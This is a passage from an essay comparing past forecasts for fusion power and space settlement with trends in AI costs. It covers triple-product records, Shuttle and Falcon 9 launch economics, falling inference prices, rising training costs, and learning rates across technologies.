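where E is the energy of one helium nucleus and R measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature. The plasma holds 3nT of heat per cubic metre and loses it at a rate of 3nT / τ. If we ignore the energy lost as radiation, the plasma keeps itself hot when the two rates are equal, which gives

nτ = 12T / (RE).

This is a version of the Lawson criterion. Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product, nTτ, which physicists use to measure progress. Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, R rises roughly as T², so the required triple product hardly changes with temperature. A plasma ignites when it needs no outside heating. With radiation included, an ideal plasma does so at a triple product of about 2.9 × 10²¹, where temperature is in kiloelectronvolts (keV) and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

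An important limitation of the score is that longer confinement can make up for low density, but neither density nor confinement can make up for the wrong temperature.

### Why plasma leaked so fast

Most researchers tried to hold the plasma with magnets. A charged particle in a strong magnetic field spirals tightly around a field line and moves sideways only in small steps, when it hits another particle. Post explained that, on this "classical" theory, heat should escape far more slowly than the maximum rate a reactor could tolerate. Confinement should also improve as the plasma gets hotter, and with the square of the field strength.

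Particles can still run along the field lines and out of the ends of a straight tube, so most designers bent the tube into a doughnut. But the field in a simple doughnut is weaker towards the outside, so the whole plasma slid into the outer wall within microseconds. Post compared the plasma to a ball balanced on a hill. By the early 1960s physicists had learned to hold it in place by twisting the field lines, or by shaping the field so that the plasma sat in a magnetic valley.

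Fusion researchers then found that turbulence was letting heat escape. Small waves in the plasma grew and carried heat across the magnetic field in milliseconds, but a steady reactor needed to hold it for tenths of a second or more. The measurements seemed to follow a rule that the physicist David Bohm had proposed some decades earlier, in which confinement time falls as the temperature rises and only doubles when the magnetic field doubles. In about 1966, results from the world's largest doughnut-shaped machine, at Princeton, also fit Bohm's rule. If the rule had been a law of nature, it might have ended fusion research.

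A Soviet machine called T-3 revived hopes for fusion. T-3 was a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device in which a current through the plasma supplies part of the magnetic field. It held its plasma for about 10 milliseconds, far longer than Bohm's rule allowed and within a factor of about three of the classical prediction. A British team went to Moscow and confirmed the result.

Post was optimistic in 1971 because confinement time grows with the square of a machine's dimensions. He thought that even a tenfold shortfall "would seemingly not be a worry", since designers could build a bigger machine. His physics was reasonable, but making up a tenfold shortfall takes a machine about 3.2 times larger in each direction, and so about 32 times larger in volume, which costs more and takes longer to build.

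### Rapid progress, then a stall

For a long time bigger machines did work. These are some of the triple products that Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collected from published experiments, with the factor by which each fell short of ideal ignition:

| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million |
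| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 |
| Princeton Large Torus, US | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 900 |
| Alcator C, US | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 |
| Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), US | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 |
| Joint European Torus (JET), Britain | 2023 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 21 |

From 1969 to 1984, the best tokamak result doubled about every 14 months. A forecaster who extended that trend in 1984 would have expected ignition in about 1990. Instead, the doubling time lengthened to four years. No tokamak has beaten TFTR's 1995 result in the figures Wurzel and Hsu published in August 2025.

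Fusion stalled slightly less than the triple-product record suggests. TFTR set its record at around 500 million degrees, much hotter than the ideal, and released only 27% as much energy as its heaters put in. In 1997, JET reached 64% with a lower triple product. In 2021 and 2023, JET's operators were practising long pulses and did not try for a record triple product, but they produced more fusion energy in a single run than anyone before, 69 megajoules at best.

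Fusion progress stalled mainly because the next machine had to be enormous. After the T-3 result, Princeton turned its largest device into a tokamak in about six months. TFTR, a later Princeton tokamak, took about two decades from the start of the project to its record. Designers began work on its successor, ITER, in 1985, and it is not due to reach full performance until 2039. Turchi thinks electric rocket engines succeeded partly because engineers could build one, test it and quickly build another, and that fusion machines may be too big and expensive for this. AI developers can still replace a model within months, although each step up in scale multiplies their costs too.

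### Was the problem money?

Many fusion researchers say they could have met their dates if governments had paid for the work. In February 1979 the physicist Tihiro Ohkawa told the San Diego Reader that fusion was "not really technology-limited". Dean argued in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002) that fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than 20 years, and he blamed a "weak-willed government". He had a good case, although he was defending his own programme, having run a magnetic fusion division at the Department of Energy in the 1970s and then led a foundation that supports fusion.

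ERDA's 1976 plan set out several budget paths, each with its own timetable, and on the lowest path the programme would never reach a reactor. The date of around 2000 belonged to a path labelled "aggressive", which required a series of large new test machines. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort with the same aim. Then the energy crisis ended, a new president took office, and the government never carried out the law. Funding eventually fell below even the lowest path in the 1976 plan.

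The 1990 panel's date of 2025 also depended on support that fusion didn't get. The panel assumed that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, and that the government would build a new machine to reach ignition. Congress provided $244 million in 1996, less than 40% of the assumed figure, and nobody built the machine. Congress also had TFTR shut down in 1997 and withdrew the United States from ITER the next year. So it is unfair to say that fusion's planners promised a power plant by 2000 and failed to deliver it.

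However, nobody ever tested the expensive paths, and a forecast is not correct just because its condition was not met. Lack of money is a weaker excuse for the forecasts made before 1980, because funding did increase in those years. Federal spending on fusion rose from about $75 million in 1973 to about $500 million in 1979, and GAO still found that earlier predictions had been "overly optimistic". In 1970 officials had said that they would prove magnetic fusion scientifically feasible by 1980. In 1973 they said the programme was slightly ahead of schedule and would break even in the late 1970s, meaning that a plasma would release as much fusion energy as it took to heat it. By 1979 they had moved that date to the mid-1980s. Laser fusion slipped faster, with officials promising breakeven in 1978 when they spoke in 1975, but expecting it between 1984 and 1988 four years later.

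GAO also warned that it was too early to assume researchers had found all the problems. Results from two large machines that the government did fund suggest GAO was right. The Department of Energy expected TFTR to break even, but it reached only about a quarter of the break-even level. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost billions of dollars and was supposed to ignite its fuel around 2010, but it didn't break even until December 2022.

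Both explanations hold, mostly for different periods. Lack of money probably accounts for most of the delay since the mid-1980s, because it left American researchers without a successor to TFTR, but it cannot explain why forecasts failed while budgets were growing, or why finished machines fell short. With full funding, the United States might well have had a self-heating plasma decades ago. A power plant by 2000 would also have required each new machine to work roughly as planned, and few earlier machines had. A sceptic about AI can fairly cite the missed dates of the 1970s, but the missed date of 2000 is much weaker evidence against an AI forecast when the funding it depends on has arrived.

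### What the 2022 laser shot achieved

NIF uses lasers to compress its fuel rather than magnets to hold it. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small metal container, which gives off X-rays that crush a pellet of deuterium and tritium so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. The scientific gain, fusion energy divided by the energy delivered to the target, was about 1.5. This was the first controlled fusion experiment with a gain above 1.

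Firing the lasers took roughly 300 megajoules of electricity, so the fusion energy was about 1% of what the laboratory drew from the grid. That energy came out as heat and radiation, which the laboratory did not convert to electricity. By April 2025 NIF had reached a scientific gain of 4.13, which raises that share to about 3%.

A power station that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would need 750 megajoules of heat from each pellet, a gain of about 365, to supply 300 megajoules for the next shot, and it would have no electricity left to sell. Livermore built NIF mainly for nuclear weapons research and had little reason to make its lasers efficient, so a commercial design would do much better. With lasers that turned 10% of their electricity into light and a gain of 100, the station could send about three units of electricity to the grid for every unit it used. Wurzel and Hsu think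 a practical laser plant would probably need a gain of about 100, and a magnetic one about 20.

A laser plant would also have to repeat the shot several times a second, whereas NIF passed breakeven eight times in the 28 months beginning with its first success. Either kind of plant needs walls that can survive years of neutron bombardment and a surrounding layer of lithium in which the neutrons make new tritium. It also has to be cheap and reliable enough to compete. Wurzel and Hsu stress that these requirements matter as much as energy gain, and the triple product measures none of them. The 2022 result was a scientific success, but it did not show that a fusion power station was practical, just as a high score on an AI benchmark does not show that a system can do a whole job.

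### ITER and the private companies

Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, agreed in 2006 to build ITER in the south of France. They originally planned to finish it in 2016. By 2015, completion had slipped to 2019 and fusion power was expected in 2027, according to a column in The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, which blamed weak management and bureaucracy. Full fusion experiments are now scheduled for 2039. That is a delay of 12 years in roughly a decade, so the remaining wait has grown slightly. ITER will not generate electricity. Its goal is a gain of 10, half of what Wurzel and Hsu think a practical magnetic plant would need.

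Private companies are trying to avoid building ever larger machines. Most have chosen designs with much lower triple products than the big tokamaks, hoping that smaller or simpler machines will be cheaper to develop and run. In the 2025 figures, their published results resemble those of government tokamaks in the 1970s. Tokamak Energy, a British company, reached a triple product of 6.3 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, between the American records of 1976 and 1978. Zap Energy, which is reviving the pinch idea behind ZETA without its doughnut shape, reached about the level of a 1974 tokamak. These firms still need to improve their results several hundredfold or more, but they can build and test new versions much faster than ITER's partners.

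Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is staying closer to physics that has already worked. Its tokamak, SPARC, uses stronger magnets than ITER, so it can be much smaller. The company aims for a gain of at least 2, and its designers' projections imply a triple product about eight times TFTR's record. Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC for 2027. If it breaks even that year, magnetic fusion will have reached that milestone 47 years after the date that American officials gave Congress in 1970.

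## Why did people not settle space after the Moon landings?

Fusion researchers still don't have a machine that can power a grid, but space planners had a working machine in July 1969, when Apollo 11 landed two people on the Moon and brought them home. The planners expected stations, bases and missions to Mars to follow within a few decades.

### The plans of 1969

Two months after the first Moon landing, the Space Task Group, a committee chaired by the Vice President, gave President Nixon a plan for NASA, the American space agency. *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) included among its feasible goals a space station for 50 to 100 people and a base on the Moon or in orbit around it. An opinion column in The Hill, *NASA’s forgotten plan to land people on Mars in the 1980s*, adds that the Moon base would have housed 25 people and that a reusable shuttle would have served the whole network.

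The committee concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years, by 1984, but it recommended only a landing "before the end of this century" and left the exact date to the President. The plan therefore didn't promise Mars in the 1980s, though people often remember it that way. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, was bolder. According to the history *Humans to Mars*, he told the Vice President, "It could be the early 1980s."

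The plan was also a conditional forecast, because its dates depended on funding. NASA would need about $6 billion a year by 1976 to develop the station and the shuttle together, or $4 billion to $5 billion to develop one after the other. It spent about $3.7 billion that year, and inflation had cut the dollar's value by about a third since 1969. As with fusion's 1976 plan, the government never funded the programme, so nobody found out whether the engineers could have kept to the dates.

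Nixon approved only the space shuttle. Crews have lived on the International Space Station since 2000, but it usually holds seven people, and China's station holds three.

### O'Neill's colonies

The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill made the boldest forecasts. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), he argued that people could build "pleasant, self-sufficient dwelling places in space within the next two decades". In *Space Colonies* (1976), he described a colony of 10,000 people, with plains, streams and animals, that could be in orbit by 1990.

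O'Neill planned to pay for space settlement by having the colonists build satellites that collected sunlight and sent the power to Earth. On his fastest timetable, major construction would begin in 1982, and electricity sales would repay the whole investment with 10% interest in 24 years. The power would sell at 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour at first and later at 1 cent, according to *A Survey of SPS 1976 PRC* (1976).

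O'Neill's plan depended on cheap launches. He assumed a price to low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, that the online magazine The Space Review puts at $937 per kilogram after adjusting for inflation. Delivery to the colony's site would cost about four times as much, and to the Moon about eight times. The actual price of reaching low orbit was around $22,000 per kilogram, more than 20 times his figure.

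Cheaper rockets might not have saved the plan. Sunlight in space is only two to three times as plentiful as on the ground, and that advantage had to cover the cost of launching and running an entire industry in orbit. Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), a blog that reviewed O'Neill's book, judges that he probably fatally underestimated the cost of producing things in space, and that research on solar cells would have been a far better way to make solar power cheaper. Energy prices fell in the early 1980s, and funding for space solar power research dried up.

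Like the nuclear planners, O'Neill expected the world to need enormous amounts of new electricity and to pay high prices for it. Because the two forecasts shared this assumption, a sceptic who treats nuclear power and space colonies as separate failures counts some of the evidence twice.

### The rocket equation

Physics makes space travel difficult in a way that engineers have understood for more than a century. A rocket moves by throwing exhaust backwards, and it has to carry the propellant that it will burn later. Propellant therefore has to lift other propellant. If v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass left after the burn, the rocket gains a speed of

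Δv = v ln(m₀ / m₁).

Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. A typical exhaust speed is 3.5 kilometres per second. The required mass ratio is therefore

m₀ / m₁ = e^(9.4 / 3.5) ≈ 14.7.

Only 1/14.7 of the launch mass, or 6.8%, reaches orbit, and the other 93.2% is propellant. The 6.8% has to include the tanks and engines. If these make up 8% of the launch mass, the rocket cannot reach orbit even with no payload.

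Engineers get around this by building rockets in stages and dropping each stage when it is empty. Suppose two stages each supply half the speed, 4.7 kilometres per second. Each burn then leaves e^(−4.7/3.5), or about 26%, of the mass it started with. If the stage's tanks and engines again take up 8%, 18% is left for whatever the stage carries. After two stages the payload is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3% of the launch mass. Real rockets do slightly better. Elon Musk's company SpaceX builds Falcon 9, which weighs about 550 tonnes at launch. It can put about 23 tonnes, or about 4% of that, into low orbit if SpaceX does not recover any of the rocket.

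The logarithm makes distant destinations much harder to reach. At this exhaust speed, each extra 2.4 kilometres per second doubles the launch mass. Getting from low orbit to the Moon's surface takes about 6 kilometres per second more, which multiplies the launch mass by at least five. The Apollo programme's Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and sent about 45 tonnes towards the Moon, of which about 5 tonnes returned to Earth.

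The forecasters already knew all of this, and it did not stop Apollo. Launches could still become much cheaper, because propellant costs very little. A Falcon 9 burns well under $1 million of propellant on a flight that sells for $67 million. Rockets were expensive mainly because their owners threw them away after one use.

Space settlement may face physical limits that nobody has reached yet. Nobody has spent years in the radiation beyond Earth's magnetic field, raised children in low gravity or run a closed system of air, water and food for a whole town. The forecasts failed long before anyone got far enough to test for such limits.

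### The government loses interest

Apollo's only customer was the US government, which wanted to beat the Soviet Union. The Space Task Group recognised that winning had weakened this motive. "For the short term, the race with the Soviets has been won," it wrote, adding that the public no longer felt the frustration over Soviet achievements that had been an important reason for accepting the Moon goal in 1961.

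NASA's spending had started to fall well before anyone reached the Moon. Its share of the federal budget peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, fell to 2.3% in 1969 and 1% by 1975, and has been around 0.4% in the 2020s. By the time of the report, the workforce of civil servants and contractors had dropped from 420,000 to 190,000. Some of this decline was to be expected, because the expensive work of developing the Saturn V was over. But a Mars programme would have needed a new reason to spend on that scale. At its 1966 share, NASA would now receive about $300 billion a year, roughly 12 times its actual budget.

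Other causes were competing for the money. *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes how the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led demonstrators to Cape Canaveral to confront Paine on the eve of Apollo 11's launch. The Task Group reported that many people thought public funds would be better spent on health, education and cities. It said that it had not tried to settle the disagreement, and that nobody could precisely determine the economic benefits of space. This left the plan with no source of funding except the government, which had already got what it wanted from Apollo.

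### What the Space Shuttle cost

As its budget shrank, NASA had to defend the shuttle as a way to save money. In 1971 and 1972 its planners expected roughly 40 to 60 flights a year, at about $10.5 million each in the dollars of the time. O'Neill relied on these estimates, and his 1977 book quoted $10 million a launch. According to an encyclopedia article on O'Neill at Knowledge (XXG), the subsidised price for commercial customers started at $38 million in 1981, and a full accounting in 1985 put the cost as high as $180 million.

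The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, or about 4.5 times a year. The whole programme cost around $300 billion in 2026 dollars. These are approximate figures, alongside those for Falcon 9:

| | Shuttle as promised | Shuttle as flown | Falcon 9 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | 40 to 60 | 4.5 | More than 150 |
| Cost or price per flight (2026 dollars) | $85 million | $2.2 billion | $67 million |
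| Payload to low orbit | 29 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 17 tonnes |
| Cost or price per kilogram | $2,900 | $90,000 | $3,900 |

The Shuttle therefore cost about 26 times as much per flight as NASA had promised. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the promise covered only the cost of running a flight, while the $2.2 billion also includes developing and building the fleet. NASA later estimated the running costs alone at about eight times the promised figure.

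Most of the error came from the flight rate. At 50 flights a year, the Shuttle would have flown 1,500 times in 30 years. Spreading the same $300 billion over 1,500 flights gives $200 million per flight, a little more than twice the promised cost. This overstates the effect, because the extra flights would have added to the total, but a vehicle with a large permanent workforce is bound to cost a lot per flight if it rarely flies.

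The Shuttle's low flight rate had technical and commercial causes. Engineers had to inspect and repair the engines and thousands of heat-resistant tiles after every flight. Two accidents killed 14 astronauts, and each stopped flights for more than two years. NASA had also assumed that there would be many more American satellites and that the Shuttle would launch nearly all of them. High prices then kept customers away, so NASA could not spread its costs over more flights.

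### Cheap launch arrives, but few people go

Falcon 9 has more or less delivered what NASA promised for the Shuttle, about 40 years late. It flies around three times as often as the Shuttle was supposed to, and its price per kilogram is about a third higher than NASA promised. SpaceX lands the booster, the large first stage, and flies it again. In an analysis of the company's share prospectus, the investor Tunguz reports that one booster has flown again 34 times and that SpaceX launched more than 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025.

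The growth in Falcon 9 launches surprised even Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and careful forecaster who grades his own AI predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counted 582 launches by the start of 2026, up from 46 eight years earlier. But he also found that only 28 people went into orbit in each of 2024 and 2025, significantly fewer than in the Shuttle's busiest years.

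About half of the Falcon 9 launches were for SpaceX itself, mostly to build Starlink, its satellite internet network. Starlink was the largest part of the company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). So SpaceX found a large market for cheap launches, but in a business that doesn't send people into space.

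Private demand for human spaceflight is still small. Brooks notes that the company Axiom sends about one crew a year to the International Space Station, mostly with money from governments that have no rockets of their own. SpaceX has also flown three tourist missions that did not visit the station, and Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, paid for two of them.

In O'Neill's plan, the adoption forecast that people would settle space seemed to follow from the cost forecast that launches would become cheap. The price of reaching orbit has now fallen from more than 20 times what he assumed to about four times, or less after inflation, but nobody is building a colony. Even Antarctica, which has breathable air and is far cheaper to reach than orbit, is occupied mostly by research staff who stay for a season or a year.

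However, a cheap settlement needs more than cheap launch. The blog caseyexaustralia (2018) put the cost of keeping one person in space at about $4 million a day. At that rate O'Neill's 10,000 colonists would cost $40 billion a day, although a large colony would surely spend much less per person. Since nobody has ever offered settlement at a low price, we do not know how many people would buy it. A forecast can be right about falling costs and still overestimate demand thirtyfold or fortyfold, so anyone who predicts a particular use of AI from falling prices has to show separately that customers want that use.

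 O'Neill's own overestimate was far larger, since about ten people live in orbit today, though he was wrong about costs as well.

### Dates for the Moon and Mars

SpaceX designed its next rocket, Starship, to be fully reusable and to carry people to Mars. Musk presented the plan in 2016, and by the start of 2018 the company said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022. It missed that date. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey only once every 26 months, so each delay tends to last at least two years. In June 2026, Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) still described a fleet leaving in the launch window that would open that November.

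Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released a group of Starlink satellites before SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). In December Musk said he hoped for a first, uncrewed Mars landing in five to six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). The forecast landing was about five years away in early 2018 and is still at least five years away nearly nine years later, a pattern that sceptics associate with fusion.

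SpaceX has also changed its destination from Mars to the Moon. In February 2026 Musk said the company would concentrate on building a city there because it might take less than 10 years, while one on Mars would take more than 20.

NASA's date for returning people to the Moon has slipped too, but the wait is getting shorter. In 2019 the US government promised a landing under its Artemis programme in 2024, five years away. The target is now 2028, two years away. On the Artemis III mission in 2027, NASA will first send four astronauts into Earth orbit to practise docking with test versions of the landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the mission is on track for mid-2027.

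The Artemis IV landing looks less certain. In October NASA had not chosen between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, and both companies still had to complete uncrewed demonstrations, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Plans 2027 Orion Docking Tests Ahead of Planned 2028 Moon Landing* (2026). SpaceX plans to refuel Starship in orbit because, by the rocket equation, it would arrive there with too little propellant to go further. Brooks cites estimates that one landing would take from 14 to more than 20 Starship launches.

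### Could the old forecasts come true late?

Falcon 9 is a good reason not to dismiss the old forecasts completely, because it made reusable rockets cheap after the Shuttle had failed to. If Starship cuts prices again, launches could cost less than O'Neill assumed, and some of his calculations would be worth revisiting.

Settlement may also now have a buyer who does not need to make a profit. Musk controls 85% of the votes at SpaceX and will receive another billion shares if the company puts a million people on Mars, according to Semafor. Some investors fear that Starlink's profits could pay for early missions, and City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* finds that the company has told them little about how much it would spend. Political demand could return too, since China plans to land people on the Moon by 2030.

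Lack of demand does not fully explain the missed dates of the past decade, even if it explains most of what happened after Apollo. Customers have sometimes been ready before the rockets were. In 2017 a billionaire paid a large deposit for a trip around the Moon, and he cancelled in 2024 because SpaceX still could not take him.

Brooks once thought a permanent Mars colony would be possible from 2036. He now seriously doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040, and he expects no settlement before 2050. He argues that the plans announced so far lack the science to protect a crew on the journey.

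The business case for settlers has also weakened since the 1970s. O'Neill's plan required thousands of people in orbit to build power satellites, whereas SpaceX builds its satellites in factories on Earth and operates them from the ground. The company's prospectus now presents a presence on the Moon partly as a way to expand computing for AI, and its AI business earned $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than Starlink, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Putting computers in space would create plenty of demand for cheap launches but would require few people to live there.

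## Are AI's costs falling or rising?

SpaceX made launches much cheaper, while American reactors became much more expensive to build, so the older technologies offer no single lesson about cost. For AI, the price of getting a model to do a given task has fallen several-fold a year, while the cost of training the most advanced model has risen two- to fourfold a year. Sceptics and optimists can therefore quote accurate figures that seem to contradict each other.

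### The price of a fixed level of ability

Developers usually charge for a language model by the token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. The research group Epoch AI took scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each score. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 a newer model, Phi 4, scored 53% and cost $0.12. On the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold each year. For other tests and scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

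Prices per token can exaggerate the saving, because many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and so use far more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software engineering, they had so few models that the data were consistent with no fall.

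The most recent estimate, which runs to October 2026, comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). It uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to most companies' models. With ability, speed and other features held constant, the price of a token fell by 71% a year, a factor of about three and a half. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and the fall came from new models that offered more for the money. The average price customers paid fell by only 17% a year, which suggests that they took most of the gain as better models instead of lower prices.

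### Where the savings come from

Some of the saving comes from better chips. Epoch AI added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which can differ a lot from speeds on real workloads.

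Better algorithms seem to contribute more. Gundlach and colleagues isolated them by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. For these models, the cost of a given score on the science questions fell 4.6-fold a year. On the estimate they used, chips became about 1.43 times as cost-effective each year, which leaves

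4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2

for everything other than hardware. That includes better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one.

This estimate is fairly unreliable. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and it covers only models that offered the best value when they were released. For all the open-weight models in the sample, the figure is 0.85, which would mean no progress. However, Gundlach and colleagues think many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also criticises the estimate for relying on two benchmarks and a short period, but finds it close to the rate at which training has become more efficient. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts that rate at 3-fold to 6-fold a year.

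*From AGI to ASI* combines improvements in chips and algorithms and concludes that the computing cost of a given job would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### The cost of the most advanced models

Frontier developers have spent these savings, and much more, on larger models. The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chips have improved much more slowly, so training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year.

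*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives an older, lower estimate. It includes chips, energy and staff, spreading the price of the chips over their useful life, and finds that costs have grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest models would cost over $1 billion to train by 2027.

The rise since then may have been slower still. By July 2026, the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, so the highest cost roughly doubled each year. Companies disclose little about their costs, so the database may be missing the most expensive runs.

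Under these estimates, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost $16 billion in five years if costs doubled annually, but about $260 billion if they rose 3.5-fold a year. The four largest American cloud companies planned to invest about $325 billion in total in 2025, so the faster trend seems unlikely to last that long.

The most advanced models have also become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a record score rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year on the three tests they studied. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on one reasoning test. Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore comes from spending more. When the researchers held cost constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast, although the effect was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering.

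| What is measured | Change per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token for a fixed score | 9 to 900 times cheaper | To early 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of a whole test for a fixed score | 5 to 10 times cheaper | April 2024 to November 2025 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Price per token, adjusted for ability | 3.5 times cheaper | February 2024 to October 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
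| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times better | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of running the best model on a test | 3 to 18 times dearer | April 2024 to November 2025 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5 times dearer | As of November 2026 | Epoch AI |

### Why repetition makes only some things cheaper

Whether these trends continue depends partly on what kind of product AI is. The next table shows how the cost of a $100 unit would change over five doublings of cumulative output, a 32-fold increase, at three learning rates: the −115% that Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated for American reactors, the 6% that an international guideline assumes for advanced reactors, and the 20% typical of manufactured goods.

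| Cumulative output | At −115% | At 6% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $215 | $94 | $80 |
| 4 | $462 | $88 | $64 |
| 8 | $994 | $83 | $51 |
| 16 | $2,137 | $78 | $41 |
| 32 | $4,594 | $73 | $33 |

Cost rises about 46-fold in one case and falls to a third in another. The reactor column extrapolates a fitted curve and doesn't record what utilities paid, but it shows how far off a planner can be by assuming the wrong rate.

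*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation for the differences. It models a technology as a set of components that affect one another. An inventor changes a randomly chosen component, which gives new random costs to that component and all the others it affects, d in total. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of these d components falls. When d is 1, only one new cost has to be lower than the old one. When d is 10, the sum of ten new costs has to be lower than the old sum, so most attempts fail.

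In the long run, cost in this model is proportional to

(number of attempts)^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If the number of attempts grows in step with output, 1/(γd) is the exponent b in the learning-rate formula. With γ = 1, the learning rate is 50% when d is 1, about 21% when d is 3 and 7% when d is 10. The total number of components makes no difference to the long-run rate, but a few that are slow to improve can hold back the whole technology.

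Costs can never rise in this model, because the inventor rejects every change that would raise them. Complexity could therefore explain why reactors would get cheaper slowly, but not why they became more expensive. Something outside the design has to change for costs to rise, as safety rules and conditions on building sites did.

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) adds another factor, how much builders have to adapt a technology to each site or customer. A solar panel is simple and looks much the same in India as in Switzerland, while a nuclear plant is complex and needs a lot of adaptation. In an interview with the journalist David Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt gave a quick test for complexity, which is whether upgrading one part means changing the others. A phone will work with a bigger battery, but putting longer blades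 on a wind turbine can wreck it if the other parts stay the same.

Schmidt also explained why manufacturers learn quickly. Engineers can adjust a production line and soon try again, whereas the designers of a large plant have to wait for someone to order the next one. But a product can be too simple to get much cheaper. Making a stone axe takes perhaps five steps, while making a solar panel takes hundreds, and each step is a chance to save money. In *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation*, Wilson (2023) similarly distinguishes "granular" technologies, which come in small, cheap units that factories can replicate, from "lumpy" ones, which come in large, expensive units. Granular technologies tend to spread faster, and their costs tend to fall faster with experience.

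### How solar power beat its forecasts

Forecasters who were too optimistic about reactors also underestimated solar panels. In 2018 the International Energy Agency's main scenario had annual solar installations declining to about 90 GW by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). In 2025 the agency expected the world to install nearly 600 GW that year, more than six times its earlier figure for 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025).

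The agency had made the same mistake for years. A chart in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* shows that it repeatedly raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay flat. Its scenario depended on government policies, so an unexpected subsidy could explain some of the error, but commercial forecasts were also too low. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The industry installed about 135 GW in 2020, during a pandemic, according to PV Tech.

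In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues found that most energy models had underestimated how fast renewable technologies, not only solar power, would spread and overestimated what they would cost. The researchers forecast costs with statistical methods that they had tested against the records of more than 50 technologies.

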